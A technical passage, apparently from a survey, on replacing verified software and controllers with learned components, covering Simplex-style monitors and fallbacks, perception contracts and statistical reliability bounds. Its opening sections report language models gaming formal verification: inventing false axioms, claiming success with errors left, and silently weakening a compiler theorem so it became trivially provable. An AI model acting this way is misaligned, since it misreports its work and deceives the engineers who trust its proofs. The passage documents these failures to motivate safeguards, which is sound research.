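The model finished in 11.4 hours at a recorded cost of $467, and Verus reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors. The library's developers had reported that their own verification took three people five months. Sun and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because people had already prepared the contracts and the order of the proofs. The system also verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher in 15 minutes for about $4.

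An earlier version reported that 97.1 percent of the library's proof obligations were complete, but a manual audit found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms the model had invented. An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof, and ten of the invented ones were false. Under one of them, any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. That would make two different strings equal, a contradiction from which a prover can derive any claim. Another five proofs worked on their own but broke proofs in neighbouring modules.

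The instructions had forbidden both kinds of error. Software enforced only one rule, that the specification must not change, and the model followed it in all 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues then added automatic checks, which they call gates, to compare the specification with a stored copy, reject new axioms, verify every edited file again and block other ways of passing without a proof. When the same model later worked without this system, it stopped after 7.4 hours and claimed success with seven errors remaining.

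These gates cover only the forms of cheating that their designers thought of. The guarantee also depends on Verus and its solver, Z3, being correct. The contracts cover the functions' results but not how long they take, so a replacement could satisfy every contract and still reveal a secret key through its running time.

Paraskevopoulou's experiment shows how a language model can weaken the claim it is supposed to prove. The model had to prove that one transformation in CertiCoq, a compiler with many verified parts, preserves the meaning of programs. People had needed several months to prove the same for a similar transformation. The model used their proof as a template and, with some human guidance, produced about 7,800 lines of proof in about 96 hours.

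The template handles programs that never end by limiting the number of steps a program can take, called its fuel. It shows that whenever the source program runs out of fuel, the compiled program also runs out when given at least as much. This fails for the new transformation, because some expressions take three steps in the source language and only two after compilation. The model removed the "at least as much" requirement from the statement and set the fuel to zero, without reporting the problem. Every program runs out of fuel when it has none, so the new statement was easy to prove but worthless as a guarantee about the compiled program.

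The proof checker accepted the change because the weakened statement was true. Nobody noticed the change until work began on the compiler's top-level theorem. The finished theorem covers only programs that terminate, so it guarantees nothing about a server meant to run forever. CryptoProver's comparison with a stored specification would catch an edit like this, but here the model had also written the theorem statements, so there was no independent text to compare them with.

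That raises the question of how well models write specifications. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications and proofs for 500 real problems from public software projects. For each problem, they model only the code that changes and use axioms to describe the functions it calls, testing those axioms on many inputs. They require the corrected code to pass verification and the original faulty code to fail it, which rules out specifications that permit the fault.

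They then tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the 500 problems. Without a specification, it passed the projects' hidden tests on 85.0 percent of them. An audit then looked for inputs on which its solutions behaved differently from the human ones, and only 58.2 percent of its solutions passed both checks. Nearly a third of the solutions that had passed every test failed the audit. Some of the differences may be harmless, because the audit treats the human solution as the standard.

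With a correct formal specification, the model passed the hidden tests on 94 to 96 percent of the problems, depending on the verification tool. When it had to write its own specification first, it did no better than without one. In a separate test of specification writing, only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit. Most of those that failed were right about the functions they covered but left out part of the required behaviour.

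A successful proof in this benchmark is usually about a version of the code written in the verification tool's own language, not the Python code that runs. A panel of language models judges whether both versions make the same change, so the result is weaker than a proof about the running code.

The results on specifications are fairly encouraging for someone replacing a verified component. The model did worst at deciding what the code has to do, and a contract extracted from the system's existing proof already specifies that. The engineer should keep that contract where the model can't edit it, and have the checker verify the entire system again after the model has finished.

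## Run-time monitors with a verified fallback

When a monitor rejects an action in a closed loop, the replacement must be available immediately and safe from the system's current state. A car, for example, keeps moving while its controller looks for a better answer, whereas a database can fall back on a slow, correct search when a fast answer fails its check.

The check also differs, because a velocity command, unlike a position in a sorted array, usually has no correct value to compare it with. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) points out that a system can still safely execute such a command if a simple, trusted controller can handle the resulting state.

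### The Simplex architecture

Sha's Simplex architecture combines an unverified controller that performs well, a simple verified controller that serves as the fallback, and a monitor that selects which controller is active. Crenshaw (2008) traces the design to a 2001 article by Sha and describes Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

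The monitor relies on the recoverable region R, a set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. Suppose someone has proved that every state in R is safe, and that the system never leaves R while the fallback controls it. The monitor accepts an action only if the system would stay safe until the next decision and be in R when that decision takes effect. It follows that a system that starts in R stays safe for as long as it runs.

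The proof is by induction over the decisions. If the system is in R and the monitor accepts the action, the check ensures that the system stays safe until the next decision and is in R at that point. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback keeps the system in R. As with checked answers, the proof assumes nothing about the unverified component. One of Sha's examples of an unverifiable component is a patient who presses a button to get more morphine from an infusion pump.

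According to Sha, engineers still have to verify that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, that the fallback runs on time, and that it works under every fault the design should tolerate. The backup unit on Ariane 501 did not meet the last requirement because it ran the same software as the active unit.

Aviation applies this idea to conventional software. The Boeing 777 has a complex normal controller and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states where the secondary one can keep it stable. Sha also describes an autopilot certified to Level A, the highest safety level, that takes steering commands from a guidance system too complex to be certified above Level C.

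### A late switch on the toy car

The simplest fallback for the toy car sets v = 0. It keeps the car in place from any p > 0, so R is p > 0, and the monitor checks the envelope p + Tv > 0. The network that failed verification because of its constant error commands −0.75 m/s at p = 0.05 m. With T = 0.1 s, p + Tv is −0.025 m, so the monitor rejects the command and the fallback stops the car 5 cm from the wall.

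Now suppose that switching to the fallback takes 0.05 s, during which the motor holds the old velocity. At p = 0.05 m, the network commands −0.4 m/s, and the monitor accepts this because p + 0.1v is 0.01 m. After 0.1 s the car is 1 cm from the wall, and the monitor rejects the next command. The car hits the wall 0.025 s later, before the fallback takes effect.

The mistake is that R ignored the car's speed. With a switching delay δ, the fallback can save the car only if p + δv > 0, where v is the velocity the car already has. A command v has to leave the car in such a state after T seconds, so the correct check is

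p + (T + δ)v > 0.

For −0.4 m/s, the left-hand side is −0.01, so the monitor rejects the command. The fastest approach it accepts at 5 cm is just under 0.33 m/s. This check assumes accepted commands take effect immediately. If every command arrives late by δ, the earlier condition p + δ·v_old + Tv > 0 applies instead.

For a car that has to brake, R depends on speed even without a delay. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, look for R with a barrier certificate. This is a function E that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never rises while the fallback is in control. For a car at position x that brakes at rate B before a wall at m, one can use

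E = x + v²/(2B) − m.

During braking, x rises at rate v and v²/(2B) falls at the same rate, so E stays constant. A car that starts to brake with E ≤ 0 therefore never passes m.

### Overwriting an action or choosing another

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, turn a proved model into a program that runs around an untrusted controller. ModelPlex supplies the monitor formulas, and the program repeats these steps:

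1. Ask the untrusted controller for an action.
2. Test the action with the controller monitor, and replace it with the fallback's action if it fails.
3. Carry out the action and read the sensors again.
4. Test with a second monitor, the plant monitor, whether the physical world has behaved as the model predicts.

For example, the plant monitor's check fails if a robot's distance to an obstacle shrinks faster than the robot's top speed allows. The program then signals an error because the safety proof no longer applies.

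Many networks score several actions, and replacing the best-scoring one with the fallback's action ignores the other scores. Fulton and Platzer proposed Justified Speculative Control in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). It removes the forbidden actions and lets the learning algorithm choose among the rest.

The difference shows up on a highway. Suppose two cars drive at 20 m/s, and the one behind runs its controller at least once a second. Its brakes guarantee 4 m/s², while the car ahead may brake at 5 m/s² and stop after 40 m. The car behind needs enough of a gap to stop in time even if it starts braking only at its next decision:

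| Action for the next second | Distance until the car behind stops | Gap it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 50 m | More than 10 m |
| Idle | 70 m | More than 30 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 100.6 m | More than 60.6 m |

If the gap is 40 m and the network prefers accelerating, then idling, then braking, VeriPhy's approach overwrites the network's choice with braking, while Justified Speculative Control lets the car idle. Overwriting also works for a controller that returns a single number. Choosing between actions requires a list with at least one safe action, and including the fallback's action ensures there is one.

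Fulton and Platzer's method also applies during training, so the network explores only safe actions as long as the model fits. When the plant monitor detects a mismatch with the model, the method allows any action, because the rules that restricted the network came from that model. The safety guarantee no longer holds from that point. In preliminary experiments, rewarding the network for returning to states that the model describes reduced the number of unsafe states. Allowing any action in a deployed system seems hard to justify unless the fallback is clearly useless in the states where the model is wrong.

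### The ABZ'25 highway study

Prebet and colleagues tested both approaches on the highway car mentioned earlier. The task was the case study for ABZ'25, a conference on rigorous state-based methods, and came with a written specification and a simulator called highway-env.

Their model has two cars in one lane. The other car may change its acceleration at any time within its physical limits. The controlled car's reaction time and braking force may vary within bounds. When the controlled car is behind, it follows the rule in the table above. When it is ahead, it has to be able to speed up before a faster car reaches it. Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that the cars never collide in either case, provided a crash isn't already unavoidable at the start. KeYmaera X took about 15 seconds to check each of the two main proofs.

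They then trained a network to brake, idle or accelerate. The verifier took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions in which the network was unsafe. Simulations started from those regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented. When the car ahead braked hard, the simulations produced 3,593 crashes.

To measure the effect of a monitor, they ran 1,000 simulations from states in which safe driving was possible. The car ahead braked hard, and the controlled car had only its weakest guaranteed brakes:

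| Controller | Runs with a crash | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| Network with VeriPhy's approach | 0% | 16.47 |
| Network with Justified Speculative Control | 0% | 16.47 |

The monitor tripled the network's score in this test, so there was no trade-off between safety and performance. In ordinary traffic, where the network alone earned 17.63, Justified Speculative Control also matched the best result without a crash. It idled in 6.3 percent of time steps, while the version that overwrites actions never idled. The researchers used a Python version of VeriPhy's approach, which lacks the original's proofs about the compiled code.

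The second network had harder training. Four in five training runs started in states from which the car could stay safe, and other cars had a 15 percent chance of beginning an emergency brake in each control round. This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs but still failed verification in 11,059 regions. Simulations from those regions crashed 4,852 times in ordinary traffic and 8,713 times with hard braking. These counts don't represent overall crash rates, since every simulation started where the network was known to be at fault.

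In 221 of the cases, the car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could, which the proof rules out. These crashes happened because the simulator moves the cars in coarse time steps. With finer steps they disappeared, while almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

The simulator also differed from the written specification in more basic ways. In the specification, "brake" slows the car, but in the simulator's default setting it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore accelerates when its network outputs "brake", because the new target is 15 m/s. A proof about the specification does not apply to such a car, so Prebet and colleagues had to train new networks with a different setting.

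Two other differences probably explain why the first network braked too late. The simulated brakes always worked at full strength, although the specification allows weaker ones, and the cars ahead rarely braked hard. The simulator also produced speeds outside the permitted range. A full plant monitor would have reported a violation in most states, which would have switched off the protection of Justified Speculative Control. The researchers had to relax the monitor, so the absence of crashes is a good test result but does not follow from the theorem.

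Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers, but add that in other projects the error may be in the model. An easy precaution is to run the plant monitor on simulator recordings before training starts.

### Reaching the goal as well as staying safe

Simplex preserves safety but not progress. If the toy car with the faulty network starts at 1 m, it reaches 0.0375 m at the end of the third period. The monitor then rejects the network's command, and the fallback stops the car. At the next decision, the network receives the same position and outputs the same command, which the monitor rejects again, so the car never moves again.

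*Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (Sprague and Ögren, 2018) gives conditions under which a system also reaches its goal. A behaviour tree is a structure, common in game software and robotics, that checks conditions in order of priority many times a second. In the paper's tree, an emergency controller acts whenever safety is at risk. Otherwise the network acts until it has used up its allotted time, after which the old verified controller takes over.

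The system stays safe and reaches the goal in finite time if:

- the emergency controller takes over early enough that no other controller can jump past its safety zone in one step
- it returns the system to a state from which the old controller can reach the goal
- the old controller then gets there without triggering it again.

The time limit for reaching the goal grows by the time allotted to the network.

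Without these conditions, two safe controllers can block each other. Suppose the toy car has to get within 2 cm of the wall to charge, and the emergency controller takes over at 5 cm and backs the car up to 10 cm. The old controller drives forward, the emergency controller backs up, and this repeats forever. Sprague and Ögren fix this by using two thresholds that are far enough apart. If the emergency controller takes over only at 1 cm and still backs up to 10 cm, the old controller v = −5p can reach the charger without interruption.

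In tests on a cart that swings a pendulum upright, the network alone took 10.3 seconds, the old controller 20.2 and the whole tree 14.8. The tree needed 4.48 units of control effort, against 3.73 for the network and 8.40 for the old controller, so it kept most of the network's advantage. In one simulation, though, the emergency controller took over when the cart was 4 units from the centre. The bound in the convergence proof is more than 31, so the proof doesn't seem to cover a threshold that low.

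### Systems without a fallback

Sometimes no verified controller is available, for example because the old component was a table that nobody had proved safe. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, build a fallback from the network itself:

1. Choose a simple form for the program, such as a weighted sum of the inputs.
2. Search for weights that make it act like the network in simulation, with a large penalty for unsafe states.
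3. Look for a barrier certificate that proves the program safe.
4. If the proof fails, try again with a smaller set of starting states, and add further programs until they cover all the starting states.

For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the search found the program −12.05η − 5.87ω. While the system runs, a monitor predicts the state that the network's action would lead to, and uses that action if the state is inside the proved region. Otherwise it uses the program's action.

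Zhu and colleagues tried this on 15 simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The shield prevented every safety violation. The table shows five of the systems:

| System | Failures of the network alone | Interventions by the shield | Steps to settle, network with shield | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44 | 59 |
| Cart with a pole | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
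| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The last two columns show why the network is worth keeping once a safe program exists. But the proofs cover a model that advances in steps of 0.01 s and uses the same approximation of motion that caused false crashes in the highway simulator. Zhu and colleagues note that this approximation can be poor for strongly nonlinear systems.

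The Black-Box Simplex Architecture of Mehmood (2021) does not need a verified controller. An unverified planner sends a sequence of backup commands with each new command. The decision module accepts the new command and stores the backup sequence only if it can check that the two together keep the system safe. If a later check fails, the system follows the stored sequence. Safety depends on the decision module's predictions rather than on a verified fallback, so the predictions must be fast and correct. Each sequence must also end in a state where the system can remain safe.

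If neither method works, the network has to pass verification before deployment. Prebet and colleagues cite the lack of an obvious fallback as one reason to verify networks in advance.

### Monitors that intervene too often

A monitor can reject harmless actions. Bohrer and colleagues' example robot may drive only if its distance to the obstacle is at least its top speed times the longest wait between decisions. With a top speed of 1 m/s and a wait of 0.1 s, it has to stop at any distance below 10 cm. At 5 cm, a speed of 0.2 m/s would move the robot at most 2 cm before the next decision, but the monitor still rejects it. Checking the chosen speed instead of the top speed would remove this restriction.

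More permissive checks often take more computing time. Zhu and colleagues compared barrier certificates of different complexity. For the self-driving car, the most complex one reduced interventions by only 4 percent and raised the running-time overhead from 7 to 27 percent. For the pendulum, it reduced interventions by 24 percent and raised the overhead by about one percentage point. A monitor can also calculate, just before a switch, whether the fallback could recover from the next state, which can enlarge the recoverable region while the system runs.

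Frequent interventions can also mean that the network is bad. In the platoon, the network often proposed another unsafe action right after a correction, so the shield had to intervene several times in a row. In the oscillator, 74 percent of the interventions prevented an unsafe decision, and the rest were unnecessary. Engineers should count interventions during testing, because if the fallback is in control most of the time, the system is safe but the learned module adds little.

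### When the monitor is wrong about the world

The monitor can only check the state that the sensors report. Fulton and Platzer assume that the learning algorithm observes the entire state directly, which isn't true if a second network estimates the position from camera images. Suppose the toy car is at 0.05 m and the estimate is 0.30 m. The monitor then computes 0.225 for a command of −0.75 m/s and accepts it, and the car hits the wall. The plant monitor may detect an estimate that jumps, but a constant 25 cm error looks like normal motion.

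If someone has proved that the estimate p̂ is never off by more than e, the monitor can require p̂ − e + Tv > 0. Such a bound rarely covers every possible image for a neural network that reads camera images. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats safety specifications for vision systems as a research programme. For now, giving the monitor its own simple sensor is usually better. A car can steer by camera while its monitor measures the distance to the wall with ultrasound, whose errors are easier to bound.

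Physical damage can also invalidate the fallback's proof. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure may change how the system moves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. They propose an architecture for software and physical failures that occur together. If worn brakes slow a car at 4 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s instead of 10 m. A monitor that still assumes 5 m/s² will switch to the fallback 2.5 m too late.

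## Statistical evidence when no proof is available

Some learned modules, especially those that read camera images, have no specification that anyone could prove they meet. To prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, someone would first have to write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody can do that. Engineers therefore test the network on a sample of images and obtain a contract that holds with a stated probability over a stated distribution of inputs.

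A network with a large input can sometimes still be verified. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) verified networks that take 1,081 laser distance readings as input and drive a simulated racing car. They could model the sensor mathematically because the positions of the car and the walls determine every reading. They divided tracks into five kinds of segment and trained a network for each. They proved that a car entering a segment within a certain region crosses it safely and ends up in the entry region of whichever segment comes next, so the proof covers tracks of any length. Another network guesses which kind of segment the car is in, and the proof allows for wrong guesses. Before relying on statistical evidence, an engineer should check whether the sensor can be modelled in this way.

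### Which estimation errors are safe

Engineers can specify the numbers that the network computes from images even when they can't specify the images themselves. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) defines a perception contract as a relation between the true state and the network's estimate. The contract allows an estimate only if the controller, acting on that estimate, preserves the invariant from the system's proof.

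Suppose the toy car's old controller now gets its position from a camera network, which returns an estimate p̂. The controller sets v = −5p̂. With T = 0.1 s, the envelope p + Tv > 0 becomes p − 0.5p̂ > 0, so the perception contract is

p̂ < 2p.

When the car is 1 m from the wall, the network can safely overestimate the distance by almost 1 m, but at 5 cm the overestimate must stay below 5 cm. Underestimates of any size are safe because they only slow the car or make it back away. A fixed error limit of 10 cm would be needlessly strict at 1 m and unsafe at 5 cm.

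Astorga and colleagues generate such contracts automatically from images with known true positions. A learning algorithm proposes a formula that holds for all the network's estimates on those images. A verification tool then checks whether the formula preserves the invariant, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't. They applied this method to a lane-keeping vehicle and to a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. One of the contracts nests several inequalities over four variables, and they doubt that people could write such contracts by hand.

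The invariant may have to be loosened first. One proof for the lane-keeping vehicle required it to move closer to the centre line at every step. Near the line, a tiny error can put the estimate on the wrong side and make the vehicle steer away from the line. Astorga and colleagues therefore imposed the requirement only at some distance from the line, which is enough to keep the vehicle in its lane.

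The safety proof assumes that the network meets the contract in every state the system reaches and that the model of the environment covers the real one. To test whether the network meets the contract, an engineer needs new images from a place where other sensors measure the true position. The images used to generate the contract provide no evidence, because the algorithm fitted the contract to them.

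Checking estimates against the contract is also more informative than watching whether the vehicle stays in its lane. An error that does no harm at low speed on a dry road may still violate the contract because it would be dangerous at high speed on a wet one. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses contracts to find the conditions in which an aircraft can land by camera and a drone can fly through a series of gates. The method can also identify conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

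### Probability and confidence

A statistical version of the toy contract might state that p̂ < 2p for at least 99.9 percent of images, with 95 percent confidence. The 99.9 percent is a share of the images the car's camera will capture, while the 95 percent describes how reliable the test is. If many teams repeated the test with new samples, at least 95 percent of them would report a share that the network actually achieves.

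*Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (Bastani, 2021) shows how to build a program around such a contract. The engineer writes the program but leaves a threshold blank, such as the score above which a detector reports a person. An algorithm then uses labelled images to choose a threshold that meets the specification with a failure rate of at most ε, and it succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ. The method doesn't require understanding the network, because it chooses only a few numbers and a safe choice always exists. A low enough threshold makes the detector report a person in every image, though it also causes many false alarms.

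A detector's failure rate depends on which images are included. Suppose 1 percent of images contain a person. The statement "if there is a person, the detector reports one" is true of 99 percent of images even if the detector misses everybody, because it is trivially true of images without people. Bastani calls a bound on this statement an implication guarantee. A conditional guarantee bounds the failure rate among only the images with people. Safety arguments usually need the conditional guarantee, but it takes more data when images with people are rare.

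To keep the total failure rate within ε when a program calls the detector up to N times, Bastani allows each call a failure rate of ε/N. For a list of 100 images and a total failure rate of 5 percent, each call may fail at most 0.05 percent of the time. A controller that runs all day may make far more calls, so the failure rate allowed for each one would be much lower.

### How many trials a low failure rate takes

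A controller that makes 10 decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If each decision fails with a probability of one in a million, and failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure in an hour is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3.5 percent.

Simply adding the 36,000 probabilities gives 3.6 percent, which is an upper limit even if the failures are not independent.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million independent trials without a failure. If the failure probability is p, n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To reject a rate of p or more, this probability must be at most 0.05, which requires n to be at least about 3/p. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials.

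The usual target for catastrophic failures in civil aviation is one in a billion per hour. For a module that makes 10 decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, that is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per decision. Supporting that figure takes about 10¹⁴ failure-free trials, which would last about 340,000 years at the same rate, or 340 years on a thousand simulators running in parallel.

Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give a rule of thumb in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a program has run for t hours without failure and we know little else about it, it has roughly an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. A year of testing without failure is therefore weak evidence that the program will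 run for the next thousand years without failure.

The trials also have to be independent, and consecutive camera images are not. At 10 images a second, 3 million images are about 83 hours of video. If images from the same minute are nearly alike, the recording counts as about 5,000 independent trials, one per minute. It then supports a failure rate of about 1 in 1,700, rather than the one in a million that 3 million independent trials would support.

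### Combining probabilistic contracts

Most systems have several components, some of which still have proofs. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines proofs with statistical evidence. Each contract has a probability and a confidence, which may come from simulation or from an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. A contract with a machine-checked proof has probability 1.

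Suppose one contract holds in at least a share p₁ of runs and another in at least p₂. Both then hold in at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

of runs, because in the worst case the two contracts never fail in the same run. This rule doesn't require component failures to be independent. The two confidence levels multiply, which does require the tests themselves to be independent. Ordinary refinement also carries over: if a contract holds in 99 percent of runs, any weaker contract does too. But losses add up, so ten contracts at 99 percent each guarantee only 90 percent together.

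In the main case study, a car with automatic emergency braking has to stay more than 5 m behind the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera's reading is, because the median of three numbers lies between any two of them. This proof covers 35 percent of the simulated scenes, so all the testing time can go to the other 65 percent.

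The table shows the lower bounds after eight hours of simulation.

| Contract | Testing all scenes | Testing only scenes without a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The distance estimate is within 0.1 m | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Full braking slows the car as specified | 99% (assumed) | 99% (assumed) |
| The car keeps its distance | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row follows from the rule above. It combines two contracts that each have 99.9 percent confidence, so its confidence is 99.8 percent. Fifteen minutes of simulation with the proof gave a better bound than eight hours without it.

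A bound of 94.59 percent still allows the car to come too close in more than one run in twenty. More perception tests could not raise the bound above 99 percent, because of the assumption about the brakes. The true rate may be much higher, since both versions tested whether the distance estimate was accurate, and not every inaccurate estimate brings the car too close. The study uses no neural network, and its "camera" is the true distance plus a little random noise. It therefore demonstrates the method of combining evidence but provides little evidence of how well a real camera network would do.

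The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. It passed all 1,752 simulated runs, which supports a success rate of at least 99.61 percent at 99.9 percent confidence. With a proof for 53 percent of the scenes, the bound rose to 99.81 percent in the same time. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts, which avoided the problem seen with the compiler, where a statement was weakened to make it easier to prove.

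Vin and colleagues fix the number of tests in advance, because a team that stops as soon as the results look good overstates its confidence. ScenicProver counts a run as a success whenever the contract's assumption is false, so its results are implication guarantees in Bastani's sense. The engineer should therefore also report how often the assumption was true.

### How a replacement changes its own inputs

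All these calculations assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in operation. This assumption may fail in a closed loop, because recordings made with the old component in control contain only the states it visited, and the new component may steer the system into others.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) tested the network from the taxiing system described earlier on 11,108 images, grouped by the plane's true position. The network put the plane in the right position class for 84 percent of images taken near the centre line, 37 percent taken somewhat to the left and 25 percent taken far to the left. They suggest that the network does best near the line because it was trained mainly on images from planes following the line. An engineer who tested the network on recordings of a well-steered plane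 would measure about 84 percent accuracy. But in operation, the network's own errors would move the plane to positions where the network makes more errors.

Păsăreanu and colleagues measure the network's error rates separately for each state of the plane. They then replace the camera and network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate in each true state. The tool PRISM combines this table with models of the controller and the plane to compute the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction.

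In this model, errors can build up even when a plane starts on the centre line, heading straight. The network misclassifies a straight heading as left 30 percent of the time. Largely for this reason, the controller steers right with a probability of 27 percent, which leaves the plane to the right of the line and heading right. The probability that the controller then steers right again is 3.7 percent, and in this coarse model a second right turn takes the plane past 35 degrees. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a failure probability of about 1 percent after two decisions.

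They also tested a check on the network's internal values that rejects images on which the network is probably wrong. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it stops after ten rejections in a row. The check rejected 18 percent of the test images. With the error rates for the remaining images, the same two-step calculation gives about 0.4 percent.

The model treats each new image as independent of the last, which gives ten rejections in a row a probability of about 3 in 100 million. In practice, an image taken a moment later usually shows the same fog or glare, so the system would stop more often than the model predicts. Undetected errors can also share a cause, which makes accidents more likely. Suppose an accident takes three wrong estimates in a row, each with a probability of 1 percent. The probability of an accident is one in a million if the errors are independent, but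 1 percent if a single shadow causes all three.

Rare errors can also be missing from the table. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the model gives that error a probability of zero, though by the 3/n rule it could be as high as about 0.14 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to account for sampling error by computing confidence intervals for the whole system, but they could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

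Separate error rates for each state correct for a change in how often the plane visits that state, but not for a change in the images within it, such as when the new system taxis at other times of day. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* therefore uses a separate table for each environmental condition. Suppose a network fails on 0.1 percent of bright images and 5 percent of dark ones. If 95 percent of images are bright, its overall error rate is about 0.35 percent. If only half are bright, the same network's rate is 2.55 percent.

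The most direct remedy is to collect the test data with the new module in control, first in simulation and then in the real system with a monitor and fallback. But each time the fallback takes over, it keeps the system out of the states that would have followed if the module had stayed in control, so data collected this way support claims only about the module together with its fallback.

### Contracts for foundation models

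Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data, such as language models and models that combine images with text. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts for vehicles and robots that use them. The model would produce an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions, units and a measure of uncertainty. Conventional software could check and use this description, and the model would not control the vehicle directly.

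The contract lists the conditions under which the model should work, such as the quality of the sensor data, and the outputs it may then produce. It may allow a set of values or state a probability. When the conditions don't hold, the model's interface should return "unknown", which the rest of the system has to handle like any other exception. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a contract only documents what the component is supposed to do and doesn't guarantee that the component does it. Their paper is a research agenda, so the evidence for any particular model has to come from elsewhere.

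Researchers have already built smaller perception systems that output sets of possible values. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024) learn from data how to turn a network's estimate into a set that contains the true value with high probability. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also uses perception contracts to infer from an observation how uncertain the actual state is.

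A monitor can use such a set instead of a proved error bound by checking each command against the position in the set closest to the wall. But if the set misses the true position in one image out of a thousand, the check is unreliable equally often.

### What the new claim looks like

The toy car's original guarantee was absolute within its model. If the camera network passes 3 million independent trials without violating p̂ < 2p, the engineer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the car stays off the wall in at least 96.4 percent of one-hour trips that resemble the tested ones.

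Every qualification in that sentence is necessary. Trip length is especially important because the 3.6 percent limit applies to each hour. For a ten-hour trip the lower bound falls to 64 percent, and after 28 hours it is zero and guarantees nothing. The old guarantee did not weaken with trip length. It also covered rare cases and cases an attacker might choose, while the new claim covers only the average over a distribution.

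Part of the old proof still holds with certainty. Within the model, the car never hits the wall if every estimate satisfies p̂ < 2p, so a crash requires a violation of this contract. The engineer therefore knows to measure violations in tests and record them in operation. A violation doesn't always cause a crash, so the true crash rate may also be lower than the bound.

Whether the weaker claim is acceptable depends on what the guarantee was for. A 3.6 percent chance of failure per hour may be acceptable if the guarantee limited wasted fuel. If it prevented deaths, no feasible number of tests will restore the guarantee, and the system should either keep the old component or add a verified fallback with its own sensor.

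## Keeping the guarantee in deployed code and after retraining

A network verifier proves a statement about a mathematical function with fixed weights. The deployed program only approximates this function, and someone will eventually retrain the network or move it to other hardware. Either the approximation or a later change can break the guarantee, even if the proof is correct.

### How the running code differs from the verified function

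Most programs store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The common 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2²⁴), but not the next one. Suppose a program adds 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracts 16,777,216. The sum rounds back to 16,777,216, so the answer is 0. If the program subtracts first, the answer is 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1.

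Each unit of a network adds up many products, and rounding makes its output depend slightly on the order of the additions. A graphics processor splits long sums among parallel threads, and the order can change with the software library, the hardware and the number of inputs the processor handles at once. On some systems the order varies from run to run.

Quantisation deliberately stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory and time, which changes the function. Suppose the network v = −9.96p controls the toy car, with T = 0.1 s. Then p + Tv is 0.004p, so the network satisfies the envelope. Rounding the weight to one decimal place makes it −10.0, so p + Tv becomes 0 and the car reaches the wall after one period.

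### Verified networks that fail when they run

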